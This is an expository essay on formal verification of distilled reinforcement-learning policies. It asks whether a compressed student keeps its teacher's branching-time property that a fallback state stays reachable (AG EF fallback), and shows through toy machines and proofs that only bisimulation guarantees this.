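# Do distilled AI policies keep the safety properties that behavioural testing cannot certify?

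## Policies, distillation and the language of temporal properties

In policy distillation, one neural network, the student, learns to reproduce the decisions of another, the teacher. Both networks are policies, which map what a system observes to its next action, such as a steering command for a car or a repair order for a bridge. Teachers tend to be large and slow, so engineers often replace them with compact students on small computers, such as those on drones. They usually accept a student because it behaves like the teacher in tests.

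Some safety requirements concern what a system does, such as never crashing, while others concern what it could still do, such as whether a drone in flight can still land. A test records only what happened, so a distilled policy may pass every test without showing that the drone can still land from every state it reaches. Describing this problem precisely requires terms from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains policies by reward, and formal verification, which proves claims about systems instead of sampling their behaviour.

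### Policies and the closed loop

The usual model of a task that involves a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The definition in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) also includes a reward function, which matters for training but not for verification, and a labelling of each state with the facts that are true in it, such as "goal" or "collision".

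An example is a machine with two states, W, in which it works, and F, its fallback state. A fallback state is one in which a system is safe and can stay, such as landed, parked or switched off. The machine never leaves F, so F is an absorbing state. In W, the action *work* keeps the machine in W, and *retire* moves it to F. The MDP does not specify how to choose between these actions. At each step in W, the teacher retires with probability 0.1 and works with probability 0.9.

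An MDP with a fixed policy has no choices left in it. What remains is a Markov chain, in which each state has exactly one distribution over next states. This chain describes the closed loop, the policy and its environment taken as one system, in which each action changes the next observation. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

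Σₐ π(a|s) · Tr(s, a, s′),

where Tr(s, a, s′) is the environment's own probability of going from s to s′ under a. As *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) sets out, the chain thus combines chance in the environment with chance in the policy. For the machine all the chance comes from the teacher: W leads to F with probability 0.1 and back to W with probability 0.9, and F leads to F with probability 1. The machine works for ten steps on average before it retires.

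A different policy in the same environment gives a different chain. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates the modelling language PRISM with a four-state example in which policies can differ only in their first decision. One action leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a middle state, from which the policy reaches the goal with probability 0.8, so the total probability of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The other action leads to the middle state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to a dead end, so the total is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Real policies act on observations, not directly on states, so they must treat two states alike if both produce the same observation.

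Many claims about a policy can be checked on the network alone. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead: for every sensor reading close to the nominal one, the network should score "left" or "right" above "forward". A solver can check that without a model of the room. The claim that the robot never collides on any run does need such a model. It does not follow from local checks, because errors can compound and cause a failure even when the policy is locally robust at every step. The claim that a policy reaches a fallback state is also about the policy and its environment together, because a network alone has only inputs and outputs, with no state to fall back to.

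### Distillation, pruning and quantization

*Policy Distillation* (2015) traces the idea to Bucila and colleagues, who compressed a model by training a student network on its outputs. The name "distillation" dates from 2014, as does the technique of raising the "temperature" of the teacher's output, which flattens its probabilities so that the student also learns how the teacher ranks the options it rarely picks. *Policy Distillation* extended the method from classifiers to RL. The teacher runs in its environment, a log records the states it visits and its output in each, and gradient descent trains the student to match those outputs. The student is often smaller than the teacher, but *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it need not be. The logged states usually come from the teacher's own runs, but they can come from elsewhere,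 because one can ask the teacher for its output in any state, however the system got there.

"Match" can mean several things. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) lists the common training losses: the squared difference between the two networks' outputs; the negative log-likelihood, −ln p_S(a*), where a* is the teacher's top action and p_S the student's probability for it; and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

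Σₐ p_T(a) · ln( p_T(a) / p_S(a) ),

which compares the teacher's whole distribution p_T with the student's. The choice matters for the machine. The teacher's top action in W is *work*, so the negative log-likelihood is lowest for a student that works with probability 1 and never retires. The KL divergence is lowest for a student that retires with probability exactly 0.1, and it grows without bound as that probability goes to zero.

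Pruning shrinks a network without training a new one from scratch. Engineers set to zero the weights that seem to contribute least, commonly those with the smallest absolute value, or delete whole neurons. They often retrain the rest to recover lost performance. Most of the surviving weights start with their original values, so the pruned network begins as a perturbed version of the original function.

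Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely, for example as an 8-bit integer with 256 possible values instead of a 32-bit floating-point number. This rounding usually doesn't change which action the policy chooses when one action scores far above the rest, but it can when the top two scores are almost equal. A quantized or pruned policy is related to its original roughly as a distilled student is to its teacher, and the term "compression" covers quantization, pruning and distillation.

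The most direct score for a finished student is fidelity, the share of sampled states in which it chooses the teacher's action:

fidelity = (number of sampled states s with π_S(s) = π_T(s)) / (number of sampled states).

When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, exact agreement is too strict a test, so the score becomes an action error, typically the mean squared distance between the two actions. The third common measure is the return, the expected sum of rewards over a run, E[Σₜ γᵗ · rew(sₜ, aₜ)], in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. It measures results without comparing the student's decisions with the teacher's. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) measured both how closely students behaved like their teachers when generating their own experience and how much return they earned.

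By such measures, compression can work very well. In *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), a student with 7% of its teacher's parameters performed at least as well as the teacher. But fidelity, action error and return are all averages, and an average can improve while a particular requirement fails. Gross had large language models write the weights of small policy networks and then edit them to agree better with a dataset of optimal actions. In one of six runs on a fuel-reserve requirement, the edits raised agreement to 98.4% but caused the policy to violate the requirement. Feedback from a model checker, a program that decides by exhaustive computation whether a model satisfies a formula, fixed the violation in one round. This run shows that a policy can have a high agreement score and still break a requirement, but it is a single run with no teacher network,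 so it cannot show how often this happens to distilled students.

### Labels, traces and temporal operators

The state of a real system may contain dozens of variables, most of them irrelevant to any given requirement. Labels identify the relevant facts. The machine needs the label *working*, which is true in W, and the label *fallback*, which is true in F. In a larger model, many states can share a label. For example, a cool machine and an overheated one might both count as *working*.

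A run of the closed loop is an infinite sequence of states in which each step has positive probability. If a run ends, its last state is repeated forever to make it infinite. The trace of a run is the corresponding sequence of labels. From W, a trace of the teacher's closed loop is either *working* for some number of steps and then *fallback* forever, or *working* forever. The *working* forever trace has probability zero, because the chance of still working after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. The run that produces it still counts as a run because each of its steps has positive probability.

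Temporal logic is a notation for claims about such sequences. Two of its operators describe what happens along one run:

- G p, "globally p": p holds now and at every later moment.
- F p, "finally p": p holds now or at some later moment.

Two more, called path quantifiers, range over the runs that start from a given state:

- A, "for all runs from here".
- E, "for some run from here".

The operator F has nothing to do with the machine's state F, which appears in formulas only through its label, *fallback*.

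The formula AG ¬crash, with ¬ for "not", means that on every run, at every moment, there is no crash. This is a universal property, so a single run with a crash refutes it. EF fallback means that some run from the current state reaches the fallback state. This is a possibility property, so one such run is enough to establish it, even if no other run reaches that state.

The nested formula AG EF fallback means that, at every moment of every run, some continuation reaches the fallback state. The system therefore cannot enter a state from which the fallback is unreachable. The continuation may differ from state to state, and the system need not ever follow it.

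A small change to the machine shows how the three formulas differ. We add a state J, labelled *jammed*, which the machine can enter from W with probability 0.01 and cannot leave. AG ¬crash holds because no state is labelled *crash*. EF fallback holds in W because the machine can retire before it jams. AG EF fallback fails because the machine can reach J, and no run from J reaches the fallback.

### Logics for single runs, branching futures and probabilities

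A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all of its runs do. LTL can therefore state G ¬crash ("no run ever crashes") or F fallback ("every run eventually reaches the fallback"). It can also be used to check EF fallback ("some run reaches the fallback"), which holds exactly when the system does not satisfy G ¬fallback. This method does not work for AG EF fallback, which requires that at every moment of every run, some continuation reaches the fallback. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) calls this pattern resettability, "there is always a way to reach the 'reset' state", and cites it as an important property that LTL cannot express.

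Computation tree logic (CTL) can express it. CTL treats the future as a tree that branches wherever the system could go more than one way, and its formulas are true or false of states. Each temporal operator must have a path quantifier directly in front of it, as in AG or EF. Because of this restriction, some LTL formulas, such as FG p ("from some point on, p always holds"), have no equivalent in CTL. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL.

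Researchers once disagreed about whether anyone needs the branching kind of claim. Leslie Lamport had concluded that linear time was the better basis for reasoning about concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, objected that his conclusion rested on a comparison of two particular logics. They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, since the properties of interest typically hold on all runs. But they argued that when a program has real choices to make, a complete specification has to require that the corresponding runs exist. For example, if a machine is supposed to be able to retire, a specification that covers only what all runs have in common would also admit a machine that never retires.

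Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces the path quantifiers with probability bounds. P≥0.99 [¬collision U goal], with U for "until", means that the robot reaches its goal without colliding with probability at least 0.99. Tools for PCTL can also compute the probability itself. In *COOL-MC*, Gross examined a policy trained by reward to maintain three bridges and found a 3.5% probability that it would violate the safety requirement within twenty years. The theoretical minimum was 0%. The model used invented deterioration rates, so the 3.5% is not an estimate for real bridges. For the machine, the probability that the teacher has retired within ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.65, and the probability that it eventually retires is 1.

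AG EF fallback has a PCTL version as well. In a Markov chain it is equivalent to

P≥1 [ G P>0 [ F fallback ] ],

The statement "with certainty, the chance of reaching the fallback is always above zero" is equivalent to saying that the system can always reach the fallback. Any state the system can reach is a finite number of steps away, and each step has positive probability, so the chance of reaching that state is also positive. The inner bound only requires the chance to be above zero, so one in a billion would satisfy it.

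### The narrow and the wide sense of "safety property"

In ordinary use, a safety property is any property that helps to keep a system safe, such as having a fallback within reach. Formal methods use the term more narrowly. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite runs, and a system has the property if all its runs lie in the set. A property is a safety property if every violation contains an identifiable and irremediable "bad thing", meaning that every run that violates the property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls such a beginning a bad prefix. "Never crash" is a safety property, and so is "retire within ten steps", because any run that begins with ten steps without retirement violates it. "Retire eventually" is not a safety property, because even after a million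 steps of work the machine might still retire on the next. It is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one that some continuation of every finite beginning satisfies.

AG EF fallback is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because those are sets of runs, and whether AG EF fallback holds on a run depends on which other runs branch off along the way. The definition of liveness also requires a good continuation at every point, but it allows any conceivable sequence of states, while AG EF fallback requires a continuation that the system can produce. For example, one can write down a sequence from J to F, so "retire eventually" remains a liveness property even though the jammed machine cannot follow that sequence.

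### The property the teacher has

The teacher's closed loop satisfies AG EF fallback. Only W and F are reachable from W. In W, the action *retire* has probability 0.1, so some run goes to F on the next step. In F, the fallback already holds, and the formula F p counts the present moment. Every reachable state therefore has a run to the fallback. The proof requires only that the probability of *retire* in W is greater than zero.

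The student's own actions have to produce that transition from W to F. If the student samples its actions from the probabilities it learned, the transition usually survives, because the softmax, the standard output layer of such networks, gives every action a positive probability, though it may be tiny. If the student always takes its top-scoring action, and that action in W is *work*, the transition disappears. Such a student agrees with the teacher's most likely action in W every time, and with the teacher's sampled action 90% of the time. The question about distilled policies is therefore whether AG EF fallback holds in the student's closed loop whenever it holds in the teacher's, given that the student matches the teacher in some stated sense, such as in its actions on sampled states, in its return, or even in every trace it can produce.

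## What it can mean that a safe state is reachable

AG EF fallback is only one way to formalise the claim that a safe state stays reachable. An engineer who says that a drone "can always land" may mean that its policy might land it from anywhere, that a pilot who took over could land it, that it lands when someone presses a button, or that it will very probably land. These requirements differ in who or what must act, and a student can meet some of them while failing others.

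### Four requirements in one sentence

**Own exit.** In the closed loop, the policy stays in control, and only it and the environment act. AG EF fallback holds there if every reachable state has a possible path to fallback. That path may depend on chance events in the environment, so the formula can hold even if the policy does nothing to reach fallback. Suppose a student always works, but on each step a power cut moves the machine from W to F with probability 0.0001. AG EF fallback then holds, although the student never retires.

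**Recoverability.** A state is recoverable if there could be another controller, such as a pilot or a backup program, that takes over and brings the system to the fallback whatever the environment does. This combines a possibility claim about the controller's actions with a universal claim about their outcomes. CTL cannot separate the two, because its path quantifiers range over runs regardless of who causes the branching. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) assigns the choices to players. The ATL formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ F fallback means that the controller has a strategy that guarantees reaching the fallback whatever the other players do. CTL's E corresponds to all players acting together, and its A to a group with no players.

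Whether a state is recoverable depends only on the MDP. Teacher and student act in the same MDP, so distillation can change which states the system visits but not whether those states are recoverable.

**Exit on request**, written AG(request ⇒ AF≤k fallback), means that whenever a request arrives, every continuation reaches the fallback within k steps. Someone has to send the request, and the policy has to obey it. This is a universal property and also a safety property in the narrow sense, because a request followed by k steps without the fallback is a bad prefix.

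**Probable exit.** P≥p [F fallback] means that the system reaches the fallback with probability at least p. Again the policy and the environment act. For most values of p, this is neither a universal nor a possibility property, because it concerns the share of runs that reach the fallback, which no single run can establish or refute. Requiring a probability above zero is equivalent to EF fallback. Requiring a probability of 1 is almost a universal property, since it exempts only a set of runs with total probability zero, such as the run on which the teacher works forever.

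Own exit and probable exit are closely related. Suppose the closed loop has finitely many states and satisfies AG EF fallback. Then, for some n and some ε > 0, the system reaches the fallback within n steps with probability at least ε from any reachable state. The chance that it has not done so after m·n steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows, so the system eventually reaches the fallback with probability 1. However, this can take a very long time. A student that retires with probability one in a billion per step satisfies AG EF fallback but works for a billion steps on average. A deadline makes the difference clear, since the teacher retires within ten steps with probability 0.65, while this student does so with probability of about one in a hundred million.

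The table applies the four requirements to five versions of the machine. An operator sends a request with probability 0.01 per step, except in the last row. The machine that can jam retires with probability 0.1 per step and jams with probability 0.01, so it reaches the fallback with probability 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91.

| Machine | AG EF fallback | Every reachable state is recoverable | Fallback within 10 steps of a request | Fallback with probability at least 0.9 |
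|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Student that always works | no | yes | no | no |
| Teacher, on a machine that can jam | no | no | no | yes |
| Student that retires only on request | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same student, if no request ever arrives | no | yes | yes | no |

The student that always works is the one from the end of the previous section. It never retires the machine itself, but an operator who overrode it still could. In the last row, any student would meet the request requirement, because there is no request to disobey.

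### Computing the recoverable set

For a small model, one can compute the recoverable set by working backwards from the fallback. Suppose the machine can overheat, which gives it five states:

- In W (working), *work* leads to W or H, and *retire* leads to F.
- In H (hot), *work* leads to H or X, and *cool* leads to W.
- In X (critical), *work* leads to J, and *cool* leads to H or J.
- J (jammed) and F (fallback) lead only to themselves.

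Let R₀ = {F}. Each round then adds every state that has a suitable action:

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {s : some action in s leads only to states in Rᵢ}.

The first round adds W, because *retire* leads only to F. The second adds H, because *cool* leads only to W. The third adds nothing, because both actions in X may lead to J, which has no way out. The recoverable set is therefore {F, W, H}. The iteration must stop, since every round except the last adds at least one state. It also produces a controller that cools in H and retires in W, and deadlines of one step from W and two from H.

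A more lenient rule would accept an action if at least one of its outcomes is already in the set. X would then join in the third round, because *cool* might lead to H. That rule finds the states from which the fallback can be reached with luck, but another possible outcome from X is a permanent jam.

Some cases lie between the two rules. Suppose *cool* in X led to H or back to X, with no risk of a jam. The strict rule would still exclude X, because the environment might return the machine to X every time. But if the outcomes depend on chance, repeated attempts succeed with probability 1. Planning researchers handle such cases with a fairness assumption. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) states that if a policy applies an action infinitely often in a state, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. Under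 this assumption X would count as recoverable, but with no limit on how many attempts recovery might take.

Once the set is known, we can label its states *recoverable* and require AG recoverable, "the system never leaves the recoverable set". This is a universal property, even though the label describes a possibility. A teacher that cools whenever the machine is hot keeps it in {F, W, H} whatever happens. A student that copies the teacher in W but works in H can enter X, and a single run that does so refutes AG recoverable. The run up to X is a bad prefix because the machine has already left the set, even if it later gets back to H by luck. Since the policy now only has to avoid a known list of states, the requirement can be enforced by a runtime shield, a filter that replaces dangerous actions before they take effect.

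AG recoverable does not imply AG EF fallback. A student that always works in W and always cools in H stays in the recoverable set, so another controller could still reach the fallback, but the student itself never does.

### Deciding whether a state is safe

Realistic models have too many states to list. Schmalz and Jain study a closely related property. They call a state safe if some policy, starting from that state, is certain to avoid all fail states forever. If J is the only fail state in the five-state machine, the safe states are F, W and H, the same as the recoverable states. Without the *retire* action, the two properties would differ, because the machine could alternate between working and cooling forever, which is safe in their sense, but could never reach the fallback. An algorithm for avoiding failure therefore does not by itself determine whether a state is recoverable.

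Their work is part of a method for testing learned policies that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method finds runs on which the policy fails, then locates faults by deciding which states along those runs were safe. A fault is a safe state paired with an action the policy takes there that may lead to an unsafe state. In the five-state machine, working in H is a fault. The jam happens later, in X, where no action could have ruled it out, so an engineer who wants to repair the student should change its decision in H. If testing finds no failing run, however, the method locates no faults and gives no guarantee about the student.

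The most direct way to decide which states are safe is to mark the fail states, then repeatedly mark any state in which every action may lead to a marked state. For the five-state machine, this marks J, then X, and stops because H has a safe action. The running time is linear in the number of transitions. But in the benchmark models, the number of fail states is exponential in the length of the model's description, and the program ran out of memory while listing them. Binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store large sets of states, also grew too large after a few rounds of marking.

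TarjanSafe, the algorithm of Jain and colleagues, works forwards instead. It searches for a safe policy from the state in question and recognises loops that contain no unsafe state. With good guesses, it visits only the states that a smallest safe policy can reach. Schmalz and Jain prove that its worst case is exponential. Their example is a large loop of d layers, with 2d + 2 states and 2ᵈ paths through it. TarjanSafe can mark the states of a loop as safe only after it finishes with the state where the loop began, so it re-examines the other states on every path. With 30 layers, there are 62 states and more than a billion paths.

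Their alternative, iPI, is a form of policy iteration. It starts with a candidate policy, follows that policy through the states it can reach, and marks a state as unsafe if every action there may lead to a state already marked. It then changes the policy to avoid the marked states and tries again. Each failed attempt marks at least one new state, so with n states at most n attempts fail. The total time is at most proportional to b·m·n, where m is the number of actions and b is the largest number of outcomes an action can have. For the 62-state example, b·m·n is 7,688. iPI's best-case time is as good as TarjanSafe's.

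Schmalz and Jain compared the two algorithms on states that small neural-network policies had reached, with 12 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit. The tasks included moving blocks, transporting packages and balancing a pendulum, in models with up to 80 integer variables. iPI decided almost every case within a second. The algorithms did not differ significantly on the older benchmarks. On a new one, based on the game Flappy Bird, iPI scaled exponentially better when the state was safe and about equally well when it was unsafe. Starting from the learned policy's preferred actions gave no advantage over starting from the order in which the model listed them, because every ordering found answers quickly and sorting took time.

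These run times are encouraging for examining a student's decisions one at a time, but they depend on having a complete model with finitely many states and asking about a single state each time. To show that the student never commits a fault, we would have to answer the question for every state it can reach.

### The dispute over possibility properties

Since the early years of temporal logic in computer science, researchers have disagreed about whether any of this is worth specifying. Lamport's *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’* (1980) grew out of a seminar at Stanford, where he noticed that people gave "not always" two meanings. In linear time, "the program does not always produce the right answer" means that it eventually produces a wrong one. Most computer scientists meant that it might produce a wrong one, which is a claim in branching time.

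Two of his arguments for linear time were technical. One was that his branching logic could not express a fairness condition needed in many proofs, that a process which gets infinitely many chances to run must eventually run. The other was that it made a useful principle come out false, namely that on any run P either holds eventually or never holds. Emerson and Halpern replied that a richer branching logic such as CTL* can express the fairness condition, and that the principle came out false because it was mistranslated. AF P ∨ AG ¬P is false in some systems, because P may eventually hold on some runs and never hold on others, but A(F P ∨ G ¬P), with one quantifier in front of the whole claim, is true in all of them. These replies answer the technical arguments, but not the question of whether anyone should care what a finished system might do.

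Lamport thought it was not enough for a system to be able to produce the right outcome. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) considers a user who can press the q key, after which a q might appear on the screen. A q should appear only if the user types one, and a typed q should eventually appear. A note on *Proving Possibility Properties* applies the same reasoning to cash machines. A customer who presses the right buttons must receive the money. People usually say only that it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money, but this is too weak, because even a customer without an account could do so if a meteorite hit the machine.

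The same argument applies to a fallback state, because a path to it protects nobody if it is never taken. The student that retires once in a billion steps satisfies AG EF fallback, but that does not help an operator who needs the machine to stop now. The student that reaches fallback only through power cuts is like the meteorite case. ATL rules out that case, because the customer has no strategy for causing a meteorite strike, but it does not rule out a path that is available and never used. On Lamport's view, the engineer should require the system to enter fallback on request.

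This is a good argument against accepting AG EF fallback as a guarantee of safety, but a weaker one against using the formula to find dead ends. If a request can arrive in any reachable state, a policy that always obeys within k steps must have a route to the fallback from every reachable state, so exit on request implies AG EF fallback. A policy that fails the check of AG EF fallback therefore also fails exit on request, and the check identifies a state, such as J, from which no later request could succeed. The check also makes sense for a teacher and student that have no input for requests, or before anyone has decided who will send them. The liveness property "every run eventually reaches the fallback" cannot replace it, since a drone that must keep its landing option open need not use it on every flight.

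Lamport himself accepted one use for possibility properties, finding errors in a model, after he learned that Bob Kurshan, whom he considered very reasonable, regularly checked them with a model checker. For example, a model of a cash machine is wrong if nobody can press a button. The last row of the table contains this kind of error because no request can ever arrive, and checking AG EF request would expose it. The newsletter *Computer Things* gives a similar case, a property of a "Retry" state that holds trivially if the program never reaches that state. Two widely used specification languages, Alloy and TLA+, have no built-in operator for possibility, so their users must check reachability indirectly, as in LTL.

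Lamport's distinction between the model and the system is harder to maintain for a distilled policy. A closed-loop model only approximates the environment, but it can contain the same student network that the engineers will deploy. If AG EF fallback fails because that network always chooses *work*, the failure is a property of the student, not just of the model.

His method of proving that a condition can always be reached also yields a procedure for reaching it. He defines a condition P as always possible if every finite beginning of a legal run has a legal continuation on which P holds at some point. To prove this, he restricts how a run may continue so that P becomes inevitable, and shows that any finite beginning can continue that way. In his example, x and y start at 0, and each step changes x by one or, if x is 0, changes y by one. To show that y = 17 is always possible, he has x move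 towards 0 and then y towards 17. For the five-state machine without X and J, the corresponding continuation is to cool in H and retire in W, which is the controller that the backward iteration found.

Moshe Vardi objected on practical grounds that CTL is unintuitive, poorly suited to building a proof about a whole system from proofs about its parts, and incompatible with methods that mix formal proof and simulation. The first two objections apply more to writing a whole specification in CTL than to adding one AG EF formula to a specification written in another logic. Computational complexity is no obstacle to adding the formula, since CTL* has model-checking algorithms of the same order of complexity as linear time alone. Vardi later co-wrote *Branching-time reasoning for programs* (Cook, Koskinen and Vardi, 2011), which reduces the checking of temporal properties to a form that existing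 program-analysis tools can handle.

The objection about simulation is harder to answer, because a simulation produces one run at a time. In *Temporal logic, CTL*, Tripakis (2019) shows that a system can satisfy the requirement "it is possible to recover from any fault" even though one of its runs stays in the faulty state forever. Observing that run would therefore not refute the requirement, nor would observing a recovery from one fault show that the system can recover from the others.

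## Which properties survive when two systems have the same traces

A student can match its teacher perfectly by four different standards: trace inclusion, trace equivalence, simulation and bisimulation. Each guarantees that the student keeps a different set of the teacher's properties. None of the four depends on how large a positive probability is, so we can reduce a closed loop to a graph with an arrow from one state to another if that step has positive probability. Each graph has one start state, a label on every state, at least one arrow out of every state and, unless stated otherwise, finitely many states.

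### Trace inclusion and the greedy student

Trace inclusion means that every trace of the student is also a trace of the teacher. It preserves every universal linear-time property of the teacher. A system has such a property when all its traces belong to a set of permitted traces, and a set that contains all the teacher's traces also contains all the student's. Examples are "never crash", exit on request and AG recoverable, as long as the labels show the crashes, the requests and the recoverable states. No weaker match could preserve all such properties, because "the trace is one that the teacher can produce" is itself a universal property.

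An observer sees only a finite beginning of a trace, so one might instead compare two systems by the finite beginnings of their traces. This makes no difference for safety properties, since every violation has a bad prefix, but it can make a difference for liveness properties. For example, a teacher that picks a whole number n at the start, works for n steps and then retires will retire in every run. A machine that chooses at each step whether to retire has the same finite beginnings, but it also has a run in which it never retires.

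Van Glabbeek proves in *The Linear Time* that the discrepancy disappears if each finite beginning can lead to only finitely many states. If every finite beginning of an infinite sequence is possible, at least one of the finitely many states available after the first step must allow arbitrarily long continuations of the sequence. Repeating the argument from that state builds an infinite run step by step. A finite closed loop always meets the condition, while the teacher that picks a number needs infinitely many states.

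The student that always works, which we call the greedy student, always takes the teacher's most likely action, so its fidelity to that action is 100%. Its only trace, *working* forever, is also a trace of the teacher, although the teacher produces it with probability zero. Trace inclusion therefore holds, and the greedy student inherits every universal linear-time property that the teacher has. But it has no path to F, so it loses both EF fallback and AG EF fallback. It also never retires, although the teacher eventually does with probability one. Trace inclusion allows this difference because it does not depend on how likely each trace is.

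Trace inclusion allows a student to have fewer traces than its teacher. The student still cannot crash in a way that was impossible for the teacher, but it can lose the only route to the fallback.

The greedy student also shows that no LTL formula expresses AG EF fallback. Suppose some formula φ did. The teacher satisfies AG EF fallback, so φ holds on all its traces, including *working* forever. That is the greedy student's only trace, so the greedy student satisfies φ too. But it does not satisfy AG EF fallback, which is a contradiction. The proof uses only the fact that a system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do, so a richer notation for sets of traces could not express the property either.

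### Trace equivalence and the trap student

Two systems are trace-equivalent if they have the same traces. If the teacher satisfies EF fallback at the start state, a trace-equivalent student does too, because that formula holds exactly when some trace contains the label *fallback*. More generally, any claim of the form "all traces lie in this set" or "some trace lies in this set" is true of both systems or of neither. The greedy student is not trace-equivalent to the teacher, because it lacks the traces in which the machine retires.

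The trap student has exactly the same traces as the teacher, but it can lose the fallback. Suppose the machine has a third action, *rush*, which leads from W to a state W′. The machine still works in W′, so W′ is also labelled *working*, but rushing breaks the mechanism for retiring, so the machine can never leave W′. The teacher never rushes. In W, the trap student retires with probability 0.1, works with probability 0.89 and rushes with probability 0.01. In each run, the machine either works for some number of steps and then retires, or works forever, in W or W′, so the student's traces are the same as the teacher's. EF fallback holds in W but fails in W′, which the student can reach, so AG EF fallback fails for the student.

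W′ differs from the jammed state J only in its label. The teacher has no trace in which *jammed* follows *working*, so comparing traces reveals J but not W′. Richer labels can help, because *recoverable* would be true in W and false in W′. They are less useful if *retire* still works in W′ but the student never chooses it there, perhaps because a sensor gives a slightly different reading. Another controller could then still retire the machine, so W and W′ are both recoverable, and the traces agree even with the extra label.

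We can check EF fallback by testing whether G ¬fallback fails, but no combination of LTL checks can decide AG EF fallback. The teacher and the trap student have the same traces, so every LTL check gives the same result for both, yet they differ on AG EF fallback.

### Simulation

Simulation compares two systems one step at a time. The teacher simulates the student if we can pair student states with teacher states so that:

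- the two start states form a pair;
- the two states in each pair carry the same label;
- whenever the student can step from its state in a pair to a new state, the teacher can step from its own state to a partner of that new state.

We can follow a student run and choose a matching teacher step each time, which gives a teacher run with the same labels. Simulation therefore implies trace inclusion.

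The converse is false. Consider a machine that works, then cools, and then ends up either in the fallback or jammed. The *early* version moves from W to either C₁, which leads only to F, or C₂, which leads only to J. The *late* version moves from W to a single state C, which can lead to either F or J. C₁, C₂ and C all carry the label *cooling*. The two versions have the same traces, but only the early version satisfies

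AG (cooling ⇒ (AF fallback ∨ AF jammed)),

The property "once the machine is cooling, its fate is settled" holds in the early version but not in the late one. If the early version is the teacher and the late version the student, the teacher cannot simulate the student, because a state that matches C would need steps to both F and J, and neither C₁ nor C₂ has both.

This formula belongs to the universal fragment of CTL*, the formulas that use only the path quantifier A and apply negation only to labels. Under simulation, every formula in this fragment that holds for the teacher also holds for the student. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. If a claim holds for all the teacher's runs from a state t, and the student's state s is paired with t, then every student run from s has a matching teacher run on which the claim holds. The parts of the claim are shorter formulas, which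 carry over at each pair of states along the two runs, so the claim also holds on the student's run.

Software verification relies heavily on this result. A tool builds a small model that simulates a large program and proves that the model never crashes. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models support safety proofs but do not cover branching-time logic.

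If instead the student simulates the teacher, purely existential formulas such as EF fallback carry over to the student. Simulations in both directions are not enough to preserve AG EF fallback, which combines the two quantifiers. The trap student and the teacher simulate each other, but AG EF fallback holds only for the teacher. The teacher simulates the trap student by pairing both W and W′ with the teacher's W, and F with F. The teacher's step from W to W matches the student's step from W′ to W′. The trap student simulates the teacher by pairing W with W and F with F, because in W it can do everything the teacher can.

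### Bisimulation

A bisimulation is a single set of pairs where, from every pair, each step of the student has a counterpart in the teacher and vice versa. The pair of W′ and W fails this requirement because the teacher can step from W to F and the student has no matching step from W′.

Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) define the relation in rounds. We begin with all pairs of states that have the same labels. In each round we discard a pair if one of its states has a step that the other cannot match with a pair that survived the previous round. We stop when a round discards nothing. For the trap student and the teacher, writing the student's state first, the initial pairs are (W, W), (W′, W) and (F, F). The first round discards (W′, W). The second discards (W, W), the pair of start states, because the teacher can no longer match the student's step to W′. The two systems are therefore not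 bisimilar.

Bisimulation preserves AG EF fallback. Let s be any state that the student can reach. Matching the student's path to s step by step in the teacher, we arrive at a teacher state t that is paired with s. The teacher satisfies AG EF fallback, so it has a path from t to the fallback. Matching that path step by step in the student, we get from s to a state labelled *fallback*. The argument works only because the same pair (s, t) lets each system match the other's steps.

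Browne and colleagues prove the general theorem that bisimilar states satisfy the same CTL* formulas. The proof is by induction on the formula and uses the fact that every run from one state has a corresponding run from the other. They also prove a strong converse, that for every finite system there is a single CTL formula true of exactly the systems bisimilar to it. To build this formula, they describe each state by the labels that can follow it, to a depth where states that are not bisimilar have different descriptions. The formula then lists which descriptions can follow which. A student that inherits every CTL property of its teacher also satisfies this formula, so it must be bisimilar to the teacher. It also follows that if some CTL* formula distinguishes two finite systems, some CTL formula does too.

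As De Nicola and Vaandrager recount, Hennessy and Milner proved a similar theorem in 1985 for systems whose steps carry the labels. The basic formula of their logic means "some step with label a leads to a state where p holds", and one can negate, combine and nest such formulas. If each state has finitely many successors for each label, two states satisfy the same formulas exactly when they are bisimilar.

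The table lists what a student is certain to inherit under each match.

| Match between student and teacher | Universal linear-time properties | Universal fragment of CTL* | EF fallback at the start | AG EF fallback | All of CTL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's traces are among the teacher's | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Both have the same traces | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| The teacher simulates the student | yes | yes | no | no | no |
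| Each simulates the other | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bisimulation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

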